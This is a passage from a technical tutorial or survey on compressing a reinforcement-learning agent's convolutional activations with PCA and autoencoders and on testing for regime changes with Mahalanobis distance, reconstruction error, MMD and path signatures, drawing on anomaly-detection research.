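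Ordinary training does not discourage an autoencoder from using all its latent numbers, so counting the ones it uses does not show how many are needed. When Fuge gave a larger autoencoder three latent numbers for the same curve, it used all three, with standard deviations of about 2.0, 1.5 and 1.1. The reconstruction was almost perfect, but its error was smaller than the noise in the data, so the network must have copied some of the noise.

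Chen and Fuge (2024), in *Compressing Latent Space via Least Volume*, add a penalty that pushes unneeded latent numbers towards a constant. With $m$ latent numbers whose standard deviations over the data are $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$, training minimises

$$\text{reconstruction error} + \lambda \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} (\sigma_i + \eta)\right)^{1/m}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\eta$ is a small constant that keeps the gradients usable when some $\sigma_i$ are close to zero. Without $\eta$, the product is the volume of a box with sides $\sigma_i$. A flat sheet fits into a much thinner box than a crumpled one, so the penalty rewards flattening the code.

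Shrinking every latent number a thousandfold would also reduce the volume, and the decoder could undo it with larger weights. Chen and Fuge therefore limit how much the decoder can stretch distances. They rescale each of its weight matrices so that it stretches no vector, and use activation functions that do not stretch distances either. A latent number that hardly varies then can't produce much variation in the output. If a researcher replaces a set $P$ of latent numbers with their means, the average distance between a data point and its reconstruction grows by at most

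$$K\sqrt{\sum_{i\in P}\sigma_i^2}$$

where $K$ is the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch a distance, here at most 1.

This method encoded Fuge's curve almost entirely in one latent number, with a standard deviation of about 31, while the standard deviations of the other two fell to 0.005 and 0.001. By the bound, fixing those two at their means adds at most about 0.005 to the average distance, compared with a typical reconstruction error of 0.06. With Fuge's $\eta = 0.01$, the penalty term is about 1.5 for the original three standard deviations and 0.17 for the new ones. A penalty on their sum would instead have been lower for the original code, at 4.6 compared with 31.

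However, the result depends on the random starting weights. With other seeds, the same program keeps two active numbers. The reconstruction was also less accurate than without the penalty, but the two networks had different training schedules, so the penalty may not explain all the difference.

Chen and Fuge proved that a linear autoencoder with this penalty recovers PCA's components when reconstruction error is as small as possible. They tested nonlinear versions on synthetic images with five underlying coordinates, on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. At comparable and reasonably low errors, the volume penalty left fewer active latent numbers than three alternatives did. Without the limit on the decoder, the penalty barely reduced the number of active latent numbers. These tests used images rather than activations, so the penalty is a promising but unproven way to choose the width for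 the CoinRun agent. A cautious researcher would start with perhaps 64 latent numbers, repeat the training with several seeds and values of $\lambda$, and treat the resulting counts of active latent numbers as a range.

Yang and colleagues used a quicker rule, setting the latent width to the number of principal components that explain 90% of the variance. This gives the autoencoder plenty of dimensions, but it also makes the code as long as PCA's, so the rule is unsuitable when the aim is a shorter code, as it would be for the single bright cell.

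### Putting the reconstruction back into the network

Squared error takes no account of what later layers depend on, so a functional check measures that separately. The researcher runs a held-out frame through the network up to the recorded layer and replaces the activations $x$ with their reconstruction $\hat x$, converted back to the original scale. The remaining layers, written $h$, then run as usual. The average change in the output is

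$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(h(x_i),\, h(\hat x_i)\big)$$

For the policy, $D$ could be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, or it could be 1 if the most probable action changes and 0 otherwise. For the value estimate, the absolute difference is enough.

$\Delta$ is hard to interpret without baselines. The first baseline replaces every frame's activations with the mean activation vector, which shows how large $\Delta$ becomes when the layer provides no information about the frame. The second is PCA at the same width, the obvious alternative to the autoencoder. The third adds random errors of the same length as $x - \hat x$ to $x$. If the autoencoder's errors change the output more than the random ones do, the autoencoder is discarding information that the network uses.

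The next layer of the running example shows how far this check can depart from squared error. It is a fully connected layer with 256 outputs, so it first multiplies the activations by a matrix $W$ with 256 rows and 4,096 columns. A reconstruction changes the result by

$$W\hat x - Wx = W(\hat x - x)$$

$W$ maps at least $4{,}096 - 256 = 3{,}840$ orthogonal directions to zero, so errors in those directions have no effect on the policy or the value estimate. Squared error still weights them the same as any others. An autoencoder could therefore have a fairly high error without changing the agent's behaviour, or a very small error that ruins it.

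A researcher could train the autoencoder on $\|W(x-\hat x)\|^2$ instead of the ordinary error, but for the CoinRun question this risks losing information about the coin. The agent generally ignores the coin, so removing that information may hardly change the agent's output. The functional check tests whether the compressed activations preserve what the agent uses. The researcher still has to try to predict the coin's position from the code to find out whether the layer encodes a coin that the agent doesn't act on.

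### Deep feature reconstruction and its successors

Yang and colleagues combined many layers in a method called deep feature reconstruction. They passed each photograph through VGG19, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and recorded the activations of all 16 convolutional layers. They then resized all the feature maps to the size of the image, averaged them over blocks of 4 by 4 pixels and stacked them. This gives each of 4,096 positions in a photograph a vector of 5,504 activations, which describe its surroundings at scales from 3 to 252 pixels. They trained only the autoencoder and kept VGG19's weights fixed.

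The tests used MVTec AD, which has photographs of 15 kinds of objects and textures, with 60 to 391 defect-free training photographs for each kind. The usual score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen defective example gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Deep feature reconstruction averaged 0.95 on individual pixels. Two autoencoders trained on the raw pixels scored 0.86 and 0.82, so reconstructing activations appears to work much better than reconstructing images. Deep feature reconstruction did worst on transistors, at 0.80.

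The twelfth layer alone scored 0.926, compared with 0.946 for the first twelve together, so one well-chosen layer may be enough. The method raised false alarms near the edges of photographs when the product filled the whole frame. Yang and colleagues suspected zero padding, the rows and columns of zeros that a convolutional network adds around its input. When they padded with mirrored pixels instead, average scores on textures rose by about one percentage point. In the CoinRun agent's last block, 28 of the 64 cells lie on the border, so a large part of any reconstruction error could have the same cause. Changing the padding of a trained agent would change its behaviour, so reporting the error separately for border and interior cells is safer.

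Yang and colleagues did not test PCA as a detector, so their results can't show that the nonlinear autoencoder was necessary. Later methods are more relevant to that question, although most recent ones use transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, instead of convolutional networks. In tests by Patra and Ben Taieb, deep feature reconstruction reached an AUROC of 93.5% for whole images on MVTec AD. Their extension, which adds a second autoencoder for the overall arrangement of objects, reached 97.7%. PatchCore, which stores activations of normal images and looks up the nearest match, reached 98.8%.

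By 2025, a descendant of the reconstruction approach had nearly solved this benchmark. In *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) report a score of 99.9% with a single model for all 15 kinds of product. The model reconstructs the activations of eight middle layers of a pretrained transformer. They argue that decoders trained on varied data tend to over-generalise, reconstructing even defects well and so missing them. To prevent this, they randomly switch off units between the encoder and the decoder during training. *SwinAD* (2026) also reconstructs activations from a frozen transformer, but keeps several alternative reconstructions instead of one.

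Researchers returned to plain PCA at about the same time. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) fits PCA to patch activations from DINOv2, a large pretrained transformer, and uses the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. With one normal photograph per product, plus rotated copies, it reached 97.1%. This is higher than deep feature reconstruction achieved with the full training set, but the much better activations may explain the difference. The result still shows that an autoencoder is not always necessary for this task.

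Several flat surfaces can model the activations better than one. In *One Subspace Is Not Enough*, Pröll and Hegenbart (2026) divide the same kind of activations into up to 128 clusters, fit a separate PCA to each, and score a patch by its smallest reconstruction error. On three inspection benchmarks, this raised the image AUROC by 1.2 to 1.8 points over a single PCA. The single PCA needed about 940 of 1,536 directions to explain 99% of the variance, whereas the typical cluster needed about 312. Differences between the cluster means can account for at most 127 of the extra directions, so the clusters must also vary in different directions from each other. Local PCA is therefore an attractive compromise between a single PCA and an autoencoder for detecting unusual activations, and it requires no network training. It is less convenient for comparing regimes, because each cluster has its own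 axes and codes from different clusters cannot be plotted together.

### Sparse autoencoders widen the code

In recent interpretability research, "autoencoder" often means a sparse autoencoder, which does almost the opposite of compression. Its code is longer than the activation vector, but a penalty keeps most of the numbers at zero for any given input. A common version is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat x = Vz + c, \qquad \text{loss} = \|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

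where $W$ and $V$ are weight matrices, unrelated to those above, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. Suppose a sparse autoencoder turns the 64 channels at each position of the running example into 512 numbers. Each frame then has 32,768 of them, eight times as many as there were activations. The hope is that each number stands for something recognisable, such as a coin or an enemy.

The decoder is linear, but PCA does not set a useful limit on its accuracy here, because PCA with 64 components would already reconstruct 64 channels perfectly. The constraint is instead how few units are active at once. Any ten active units can produce only a flat set of at most ten dimensions, but different inputs activate different units, so the reconstructions lie on many flat pieces. In this respect, a sparse autoencoder is more like local PCA than like a narrow autoencoder.

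In the supplement to *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on several vision networks, including a ResNet, which is convolutional. On the ResNet they found very consistent trends across types of sparse autoencoder and code lengths. They also trained a linear classifier to recognise ImageNet classes from the codes. For the sparsest codes, accuracy improved when they skipped the encoder's activation function, which sets most of the numbers to zero. The activation function can therefore remove information about the image that is still present in $Wx + b$, the encoder's output before activation. A sparse autoencoder is useful for finding which recognisable features differ between regimes, but it does not supply the few coordinates needed to plot or measure the regimes as a whole.

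### Different codes from different training runs

PCA gives the same components every time, apart from their signs and cases where eigenvalues are tied. A narrow autoencoder usually does not, because its random starting weights influence which of many equally good codes training finds. In *PCA-Guided Autoencoding for Structured Dimensionality Reduction in Active Infrared Thermography*, Salah, Saeed and colleagues (2025) trained the same autoencoder three times on recordings of how heated materials cool. Images of the first latent variable differed visibly between runs. These recordings are not convolutional activations, but the cause of the variation is not specific to heat measurements.

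Individual latent numbers have no fixed meaning from run to run, so a plot from one training run is weak evidence about how regimes differ. Two regimes may separate along the first latent number in one run and overlap along it in the next. A researcher should train perhaps five autoencoders with different seeds and trust only the differences that recur. It is better to compare quantities that do not depend on the choice of axes, such as how well a flexible classifier can tell the regimes apart.

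Salah and colleagues make the code itself more stable by tying it to PCA. Before training, they compute the first $k$ PCA coordinates $z'$ of each data point. They then train the autoencoder to minimise the reconstruction error plus

$$1 - \frac{z \cdot z'}{\|z\|\,\|z'\|}$$

The second term is zero when the code $z$ points in the same direction as $z'$. In tests on plastic and carbon-fibre samples, the codes stayed aligned with the principal components and showed hidden defects with better contrast than the other methods tested.

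Aligning the codes with PCA limits the information they can add to it. If the alignment were perfect, each code would be the PCA coordinates multiplied by a positive number, so the ratios between latent numbers would be exactly those of PCA and only the code's length could add information. With the two row waves of the bright-cell example, all eight positions in a row have the same PCA coordinates, so their perfectly aligned codes could differ only in length. A weaker alignment leaves more freedom but also allows more variation between runs. Salah and colleagues add the two terms with equal weight, but someone adapting the method to convolutional activations should probably vary the balance and check how much of the advantage over PCA in held-out error remains.

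If reproducible codes matter most, the researcher can keep PCA as the encoder and train only a nonlinear decoder. However, the codes are then the same as PCA's, so they are no better for comparing regimes.

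## Training on the normal regime and comparing others with it

If a compressor is trained only on normal activations, a change of regime may show up as latent codes that move away from those of normal activations, or as worse reconstructions. To judge either change, the researcher needs a baseline from normal frames left out of training.

### The procedure

1. Record the chosen layer's activations in the normal regime and split the frames by level into a training set, a set for choosing the latent width, and a held-out set.
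2. Fit PCA or an autoencoder to the training set.
3. Freeze the result, including the means and standard deviations used for scaling.
4. Encode and reconstruct the held-out normal activations. Compute the mean $\mu_z$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_z$ of their codes, and the average and 99th percentile of their reconstruction errors.
5. Run the same network in the changed regime, record the same layer, and pass the activations through the frozen compressor.
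6. Compare the new codes and errors with the baseline from step 4.

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) followed the same order to detect changes in sets of images, fitting each compressor to training images and then comparing held-out images with images from the changed set. Errors are usually lower on the training frames, so if those frames set the baseline, every other set would seem to have excess error, even one from the normal regime.

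The frames from different regimes should also match as closely as possible. If the CoinRun agent spends more time at the end wall in one regime, the activations will differ for that reason alone. A researcher can avoid this by rendering the same game states twice, with only the coin moved, and recording the activations for both versions.

### Why the other regime stays out of the fit

Fitting on the normal regime gives a fixed set of coordinates. A researcher can later add a third or fourth regime without changing the results for the second, and doesn't need examples of new regimes in advance.

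Suppose a layer has three units whose activations vary independently in the normal regime, with variances 4, 1 and 0. The changed regime has the same variances, but the third activation is always higher by 6. PCA with two components, fitted on normal frames, keeps the first two units. It reconstructs normal frames perfectly and gives every changed frame a squared error of 36.

If the researcher instead fits PCA on an equal mixture of both regimes, the third unit has a variance of 9, because its value in each regime differs from the overall mean by 3. PCA now keeps the first and third units and discards the second. The average reconstruction error is 1 in both regimes, so it no longer distinguishes them. The difference now appears in the latent space, where it is easy to plot, but its size there depends on how many frames of each regime the mixture contains.

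The same thing happens with real data. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, analysed spectra of 180 archaeological glass vessels, each measured at 750 wavelengths. Ordinary PCA did not reveal the unusual vessels, because the fitted subspace had tilted towards them. A robust version, which fits the majority of the data, revealed many of them. Fitting on both regimes can still be useful afterwards, to describe a difference that the first comparison found.

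### Displacement in the latent space

The first measurement is how far the codes have moved. Ordinary Euclidean distance is a poor choice because a latent number that varies widely in the normal regime can shift a lot without leaving its usual range. The Mahalanobis distance takes the normal spread into account:

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_z)^\top \Sigma_z^{-1} (z-\mu_z)}$$

In another invented example, two uncorrelated latent numbers have variances of 4 and 1 in the normal regime, and the changed regime shifts their mean by $(2, 2)$. The two distances are

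$$\sqrt{2^2+2^2} \approx 2.83, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2^2}{4}+\frac{2^2}{1}} = \sqrt5 \approx 2.24$$

The shift is one standard deviation along the first axis and two along the second, so the second contributes four times as much to the squared Mahalanobis distance.

A distance of 2.24 would not be unusual for a single frame. If the normal codes are Gaussian, about 8% of normal frames lie at least that far from the mean. The same distance would be a very large shift for the mean code of many frames. With 100 independent frames, the mean code has standard errors of 0.2 along one axis and 0.1 along the other, so the shift is 10 and 20 standard errors, respectively. The researcher should therefore report the distance of the regime's mean code separately from the distances of individual frames.

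The Mahalanobis distance also removes part of the ambiguity in an autoencoder's code. If one training run produces the code $z$ and another produces $Cz$, for some invertible matrix $C$, the covariance changes from $\Sigma_z$ to $C\Sigma_z C^\top$. This cancels the change in the code, so the distances stay the same. Nonlinear changes do not cancel in this way, so distances from different runs of a nonlinear autoencoder can still disagree.

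The mean and covariance must come from normal frames only. Rousseeuw and Hubert plotted body weight against brain weight for 28 animals, three of them dinosaurs with heavy bodies and small brains. When they computed the covariance from all 28, the dinosaurs inflated it so much that their own distances from the mean looked unremarkable.

### Reconstruction error beyond the baseline

The second measurement compares reconstruction errors. If $e(x) = \|x-\hat x\|^2$ is the error of a frame, $x_i$ are the $n$ held-out normal activation vectors and $x'_j$ are the $m$ vectors from the changed regime, the excess error is

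$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e(x'_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e(x_i)$$

A few badly reconstructed frames among thousands of ordinary ones barely change the average error, so it is worth also reporting the share of changed frames whose error exceeds the 99th percentile for normal frames. If nothing had changed, this share should be about 1%.

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, combined the two measurements into one score by dividing each by its standard deviation on held-out normal data and adding the results. They worked with raw images rather than activations, training autoencoders on a single handwritten digit and trying to detect the other nine. In their main comparison, the combined score had a higher AUROC than reconstruction error alone for eight of the ten digits. For the digit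 8, it rose from 0.778 to 0.836, but for the digit 5 it fell from 0.920 to 0.802. A single score may be convenient for an alarm, but someone comparing regimes can't tell from it which measurement has changed.

### Four combinations

Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the same two quantities for PCA in a diagram called an outlier map. One axis is a point's robust Mahalanobis distance within the retained subspace, and the other is its distance to that subspace, which is the square root of its reconstruction error. When the diagram is used to compare regimes, each of its four corners suggests a different explanation.

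| Displacement | Excess error | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No change, or one that these measurements cannot detect |
| High | Low | Familiar kinds of variation, with unusual values or combinations |
| Low | High | Variation in directions that the compressor does not represent |
| High | High | Unusual values together with new directions |

With PCA, the two measurements are geometrically separate, because adding a vector at right angles to the retained subspace changes the error but not the code. A nonlinear encoder isn't guaranteed to keep them separate, because training determines its output only on and near the normal activations. A new direction may also change the code, and unfamiliar activations may reconstruct well, so the table is a more reliable guide for PCA than for an autoencoder.

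*Interactive and Robust PCA Graphics with FSDA in MATLAB* (2026) adds a joint threshold for both distances, which becomes stricter as the number of points grows. With 10,000 frames and an overall level of 99%, the method would flag a frame only if it were unusual at a level of one in a million. This keeps false alarms rare, but it is better suited to finding single odd frames than to comparing regimes, where a small shift shared by every frame can matter more.

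Low values on both measurements do not prove that behaviour is unchanged. Suppose a coin shifts the activations by 0.5 along a direction that the compressor discards and that was constant in the normal regime. This adds 0.25 to the squared error. If normal errors average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, the average is uncertain by about 0.3 even with 1,000 independent frames, so the increase is too small to detect. But if the next layer multiplies the activation along that direction by 20, its input changes by 10, which could easily alter the agent's action.

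Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a compressor can map different input distributions to the same code distribution, but speculate that this is very unlikely unless someone constructs such a case deliberately. Their view seems too optimistic for activations, because ordinary training can leave a useful feature in a low-variance direction.

High values do not prove that behaviour has changed, either. In one of their experiments, the normal images showed objects from angles between 0° and 175°, and the changed images showed them from the other side. The tests clearly detected the difference, but a classifier's accuracy did not suffer. To find out whether behaviour has changed, a researcher should compare the network's outputs and the agent's actions directly. The researcher should also check the outcome separately, because an agent that acts exactly as before can still fail if the goal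 has moved.

### Testing whole distributions

A regime can change the distribution of the codes without moving their mean. Suppose a latent number is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in the normal regime, but in the changed regime it is −1 in half of the frames and 1 in the other half. Its mean and variance are the same in both regimes, so neither the displacement of the mean nor the average squared Mahalanobis distance changes.

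The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Rabanser and colleagues used, can detect such differences. It compares how similar codes are within each regime with how similar they are across the two:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(z_1,z_2) + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(z'_1,z'_2) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(z,z'), \qquad \kappa(a,b) = e^{-\|a-b\|^2/\sigma}$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two different codes from the normal regime, and $z'_1$ and $z'_2$ are two from the changed one. The similarity $\kappa$ is 1 for identical codes and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Rabanser and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. With this $\kappa$ and unlimited data, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

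A permutation test shows whether an observed value is larger than chance would produce. The researcher pools the codes, randomly reassigns them to two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the discrepancy, perhaps 999 times. If 9 of these values are at least as large as the original, the p-value is 10 out of 1,000, or 0.01, counting the original value.

For an agent's frames, the researcher should reassign whole levels. Shuffling frames individually would treat many thousands of frames from a few hundred levels as independent observations, and the test would report differences far too often. Rescaling the codes first with the covariance of the normal regime also helps, because $\kappa$ depends on Euclidean distance and the scale of an autoencoder's axes is arbitrary.

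A simpler option is to test each latent number separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. To allow for the number of tests, the researcher divides the usual 5% threshold by the latent width, which gives about 0.3% for 16 numbers. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that this did about as well as the MMD on their images. However, testing each number separately cannot detect a change that affects only how two latent numbers depend on each other.

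### Testing paths over time

Two regimes can also visit the same codes in a different order. Suppose the code moves once anticlockwise around a circle of radius 1 in every normal level, and once clockwise in every changed level. The two sets of frames are identical, so every measurement so far finds no difference. The signed area that a path encloses does distinguish them:

$$A = \frac12\int (z_1\,dz_2 - z_2\,dz_1)$$

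In this formula, $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two latent numbers. The area is $\pi$ for the anticlockwise paths and $-\pi$ for the clockwise ones.

Signed area is one part of a path's signature, a list of integrals that begins with the net displacement and continues with terms that depend on the order of movements. *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (Alden, Horvath and Issa, 2025) explains how to apply the MMD to signatures, which gives a test of whether two sets of paths come from the same random process. For CoinRun, each path would be the sequence of codes from one level, and the permutation test would reassign whole paths. The signature does not depend on how fast a path is travelled, so comparing speeds requires adding time as an extra coordinate.

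*Signature moments to characterize laws of stochastic processes* (2018) tried such a test on simple random walks and random walks whose next step depends on their past. One version still detected the difference with much of the data along each path removed. But Alden and colleagues give examples in which a signature test misses a real difference, so a negative result is weak evidence that the dynamics are the same.

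Mukherjee, Soderstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Data Analysis for High-Dimensional Dynamic Process Monitoring*, show how much a frame-by-frame comparison can miss, although their data came from sensors in a chemical plant. The data covered about 63 days and six known events. PCA and an autoencoder, both fitted on normal operation, had clearly higher reconstruction errors only during the shutdown and the start-up that followed. Their errors barely changed during the four smaller events, such as a cut in the production rate.

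A second autoencoder tracked how quickly its latent code moved, but it also responded only to the two major events. The method that responded to all six events summarised the shape of the data in each one-day window, then modelled how that summary changed. One-day windows give coarse timing when the shortest event lasted 40 minutes, but the comparison suggests that the choice of representation matters as much as tracking change over time.

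### A test on agents under visual shifts

The closest published example of the whole procedure uses PCA. In *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside an agent when a game looks different but its rules stay the same. Their main environment is a platform game in which the agent has to move to the right past obstacles. The agent's three convolutional layers feed into fully connected layers that output 256 numbers, which a policy network turns into actions. They analysed these 256 numbers, so their results describe a summary of the convolutional activations rather than a convolutional layer itself.

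The researchers trained the agent with one fixed appearance, then froze the agent and collected normal activations while its position and the layout varied. They then held the game state fixed and changed one aspect of the appearance at a time: the background, the number of moving shapes that resemble the agent, or the agent's look.

The first principal component of the normal activations explained about 60% of the variance, and the first ten together explained just over 88%. The researchers projected the changed activations onto the same components and measured how much of the squared shift in the mean fell within the first ten. They did the same for the changes in variance.

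| Change in appearance | Mean shift within the first ten components | Variance change within the first ten components |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 87.5% | nearly all |
| Shapes resembling the agent | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| Look of the agent | 85.2% | 99.4% |

They also fitted a separate PCA to the changed activations to see whether the main directions had rotated. They compared the two leading 100-dimensional subspaces using the cosines of their principal angles, where a cosine of 1 means that the subspaces share a direction exactly. The cosine was 1.0 for the best-aligned pair of directions and still about 0.995 some thirty pairs further down. Two random subspaces of this size would have a best cosine of about 0.98, so the 1.0 alone is weak evidence that the directions stayed the same, but the alignment thirty pairs down is far better than chance.

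Zelezetsky and colleagues conclude that visual changes mostly shift and rescale activations along directions that were already important in training, so displacement is high and excess error is low. They found the same pattern in five games from Procgen, the collection that includes CoinRun, and in agents that saw real video in the background.

For the first ten components, mean shifts accounted for about 67% of the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that points of one distribution have to move to turn it into the other. Variance changes accounted for 7%, and changes in shape for the remaining 25% or so. Means and variances don't capture those changes in shape, which is a good reason to add a test that compares whole distributions.

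The evidence that the shift is concentrated in a few directions is weaker than it looks from the table. If the mean moved by the same number of standard deviations along all 256 components, the first ten would contain about 88% of the squared shift, because they have about 88% of the variance. The shares for the background and the agent's look are no higher than that. Measured in standard deviations (Mahalanobis distance), these shifts may be spread over many components, and low-variance components can matter to a policy.

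The baseline is also a problem because the normal activations come from many positions and layouts, whereas the changed ones come from a single game state. Even with the normal appearance, that state would probably have a different mean from the full set, mostly along directions in which the normal activations already vary. Comparing the changed frames with frames of the same state in its normal appearance would separate this effect from that of the visual change.

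A training experiment gives more direct evidence that the leading directions matter. Adding noise along them during training helped agents cope with new appearances and raised peak returns in the platform game by up to 20%. Equal noise in all directions made performance worse. However, the effect of a given displacement on behaviour varied a lot. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a perturbation of 0.9 standard deviations along the first component changed the policy about twelve times as much in the Procgen game Heist as in Dodgeball.

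Two stronger changes did produce variation outside the main training directions: inverting all the colours, and changing the background, the extra shapes and the agent's look together. The strongest video backgrounds also increased variation outside the first ten components in the pretrained transformer DINOv2, and to a lesser extent in the convolutional network trained on the task. PCA is therefore a sensible first choice for detecting mild visual changes, but these results do not show how it would compare with an autoencoder on the same activations.

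### Reading activations with a second network

Activation anomaly analysis skips the compression and trains a second network to recognise unusual activations directly. Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger (2020), in *A3*, combine three parts:

- The target network is the one under study, already trained on normal data, and its weights stay fixed.
- The anomaly network produces artificial abnormal inputs. In most experiments it simply generated random noise.
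- The alarm network receives the target's hidden activations and outputs the probability that the input is abnormal.

The alarm network learns to label known examples correctly and to label the artificial inputs as abnormal, with a weight of 0.1 on the second task. In one experiment, the target was a convolutional autoencoder for the digits 0 to 5, and the alarm network also had 100 labelled examples of the digits 6 and 7. It detected new images of 6 and 7 with an AUROC of 0.99, compared with 0.69 for the autoencoder's reconstruction error. When the test also included 8 and 9, which the alarm network had never seen, its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.72 for reconstruction error.

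The labelled examples explain much of this advantage. In four experiments without them, where a variational autoencoder generated the abnormal inputs, average scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.98. In one of these experiments, the standard deviation between runs was 0.23, so the method was unreliable without examples of the changed regime.

Kozłowski, Ponikowski and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-end Convolutional Activation Anomaly Analysis for Anomaly Detection*, adapted the method to feature maps. They shrink the maps from all the convolutional layers to the size of the smallest, stack them as channels, and feed them to a convolutional alarm network, which preserves spatial position. The average AUROC was 0.92 on CIFAR-10 with one class as normal and the other nine as abnormal. The alarm network was trained on labelled examples of the abnormal classes, so this result is weak evidence about performance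 on unfamiliar regimes. They also train the target and alarm networks together, which would be unsuitable for studying an existing agent because it changes the agent's activations.

With enough frames from both regimes, an alarm network can detect whether the activations differ at all, including in directions that PCA or an autoencoder would discard. But it outputs a single probability, so it gives no coordinates for describing the difference. A third regime may also need a new alarm network.

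### Controls

A clear difference between two regimes can have several causes besides what the network has learned. The researcher should repeat the comparison with each of the following changes:

| Control | What a similar result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Two groups of held-out normal levels in place of two regimes | The difference is within normal variation |
| PCA at the same latent width, on the same scaled activations | The autoencoder is unnecessary |
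| An untrained copy of the agent's network | The difference comes from the images and the architecture, not from learning |
| An autoencoder trained on the raw frames | The change is visible in the pixels, so detecting it reveals little about the layer |
| Several training runs of the autoencoder and of the agent | The difference does not depend on one set of random starting weights |

The second and third controls are easy to underestimate. Earlier plots of an untrained policy network showed that order in the activations need not come from learning. In a comparison of compressors, Rabanser and colleagues similarly found that training an autoencoder did not improve the detection of changes in images. They reduced the images to 32 numbers and, using the MMD and 1,000 changed images, detected 55% of the simulated changes with PCA, 59% with a trained autoencoder and 61% with an autoencoder with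 random weights. An untrained autoencoder is therefore a useful extra control.

Several training runs are necessary because agents with the same training setup can learn different things. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studied agents that learned to reach an object in a maze and then had to choose between its colour and its shape. Changing only the random seed could switch an agent's preference from colour to shape. The units of separately trained agents do not correspond, so each agent needs its own compressor and normal baseline. The researcher can then compare summary results across agents, such as the Mahalanobis distance of the changed regime's mean code or the share of frames above the 99th percentile.

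## What tests show, and how the comparison can mislead

The most relevant tests come from out-of-distribution detection, where researchers try to recognise inputs unlike a network's training data. They treat the training images as normal and flag an input when the compressor's reconstruction error is high. In these tests, rescaling the activations mattered more than replacing a linear compressor with a nonlinear one.

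### Foreign photographs in an image classifier

In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) studied a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This convolutional network averages each of its last feature maps over all positions just before its final layer, which gives 2,048 numbers per image. The researchers fitted PCA to these numbers for the training images, then compared its reconstruction errors on new ImageNet photographs with those on photographs from iNaturalist (species), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures.

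They also tested kernel PCA, an older way to describe curved clouds without training a network. (A kernel in this sense is a measure of similarity between two vectors and has nothing to do with convolution kernels.) The method applies a fixed nonlinear map $\Phi$ to each vector, runs ordinary PCA on the results, and measures the reconstruction error there. A flat surface after the map can correspond to a curved one before it. For the Gaussian kernel,

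$$\kappa(a,b) = e^{-\gamma\|a-b\|^2},$$

the exact map has infinitely many coordinates, so the researchers approximated it with 4,096 cosines of the form $\cos(\omega_i^\top x + u_i)$, where $\omega_i$ and $u_i$ are random. Kernel PCA therefore doubles the number of coordinates here before PCA reduces it.

The table gives the AUROC in percent, where 50% is chance.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
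|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 52.0 | 44.9 | 45.2 | 87.8 | 57.5 |
| PCA on vectors scaled to length 1 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 98.3 | 83.9 |
| Gaussian kernel PCA | 50.8 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 50.6 |
| Gaussian kernel PCA on scaled vectors | 89.3 | 83.7 | 78.9 | 98.1 | 87.5 |

Plain PCA detected textures well but did poorly on the other collections. On SUN and Places it scored below 50%, which means the foreign photographs tended to have lower errors than the normal ones. Dividing each vector by its length raised the average by 26 points, and the Gaussian kernel then added fewer than 4. Plain PCA's low scores are therefore weak evidence that the activations were too curved for PCA.

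Fang and colleagues attribute the effect of scaling to a difference in length between the activation vectors of normal and foreign images. A simplified example, which ignores the mean, shows how this difference can mislead. Suppose a normal vector has length 10 and a tenth of its squared length lies outside PCA's subspace, so its error is 10. A foreign vector has length 5 and three tenths of its squared length outside, so its error is 7.5. The foreign vector fits the subspace worse but has the lower error. After both vectors are scaled to length 1, the errors are 0.1 and 0.3, so the foreign vector correctly has the higher error.

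Scaling is also a nonlinear operation, and the researchers describe it as a kernel, the cosine kernel. PCA works much better on the scaled vectors, even though they lie on a sphere, which is a curved surface. But scaling discards the vectors' lengths. If a regime doubles every activation, the scaled vectors stay the same, so a researcher who scales the activations should compare their lengths separately.

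The Gaussian kernel without scaling did worse than plain PCA, so adding nonlinearity does not help by itself. One likely reason is the kernel's width. If $\gamma$ is too large for the data, the similarity between any two different vectors is almost zero. For example, two vectors of equal length at an angle of 60° are separated by a distance equal to that length, so with $\gamma = 1$ their similarity is 0.37 if they have length 1 but $e^{-900}$ if they have length 30. When all similarities are almost zero, the map places the vectors nearly at right angles, and PCA has no structure to find. All new images would then have about the same error, which would explain scores so close to 50% on all four collections. If $\gamma$ is too small, the errors approach those of ordinary PCA.

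### An autoencoder on the same activations

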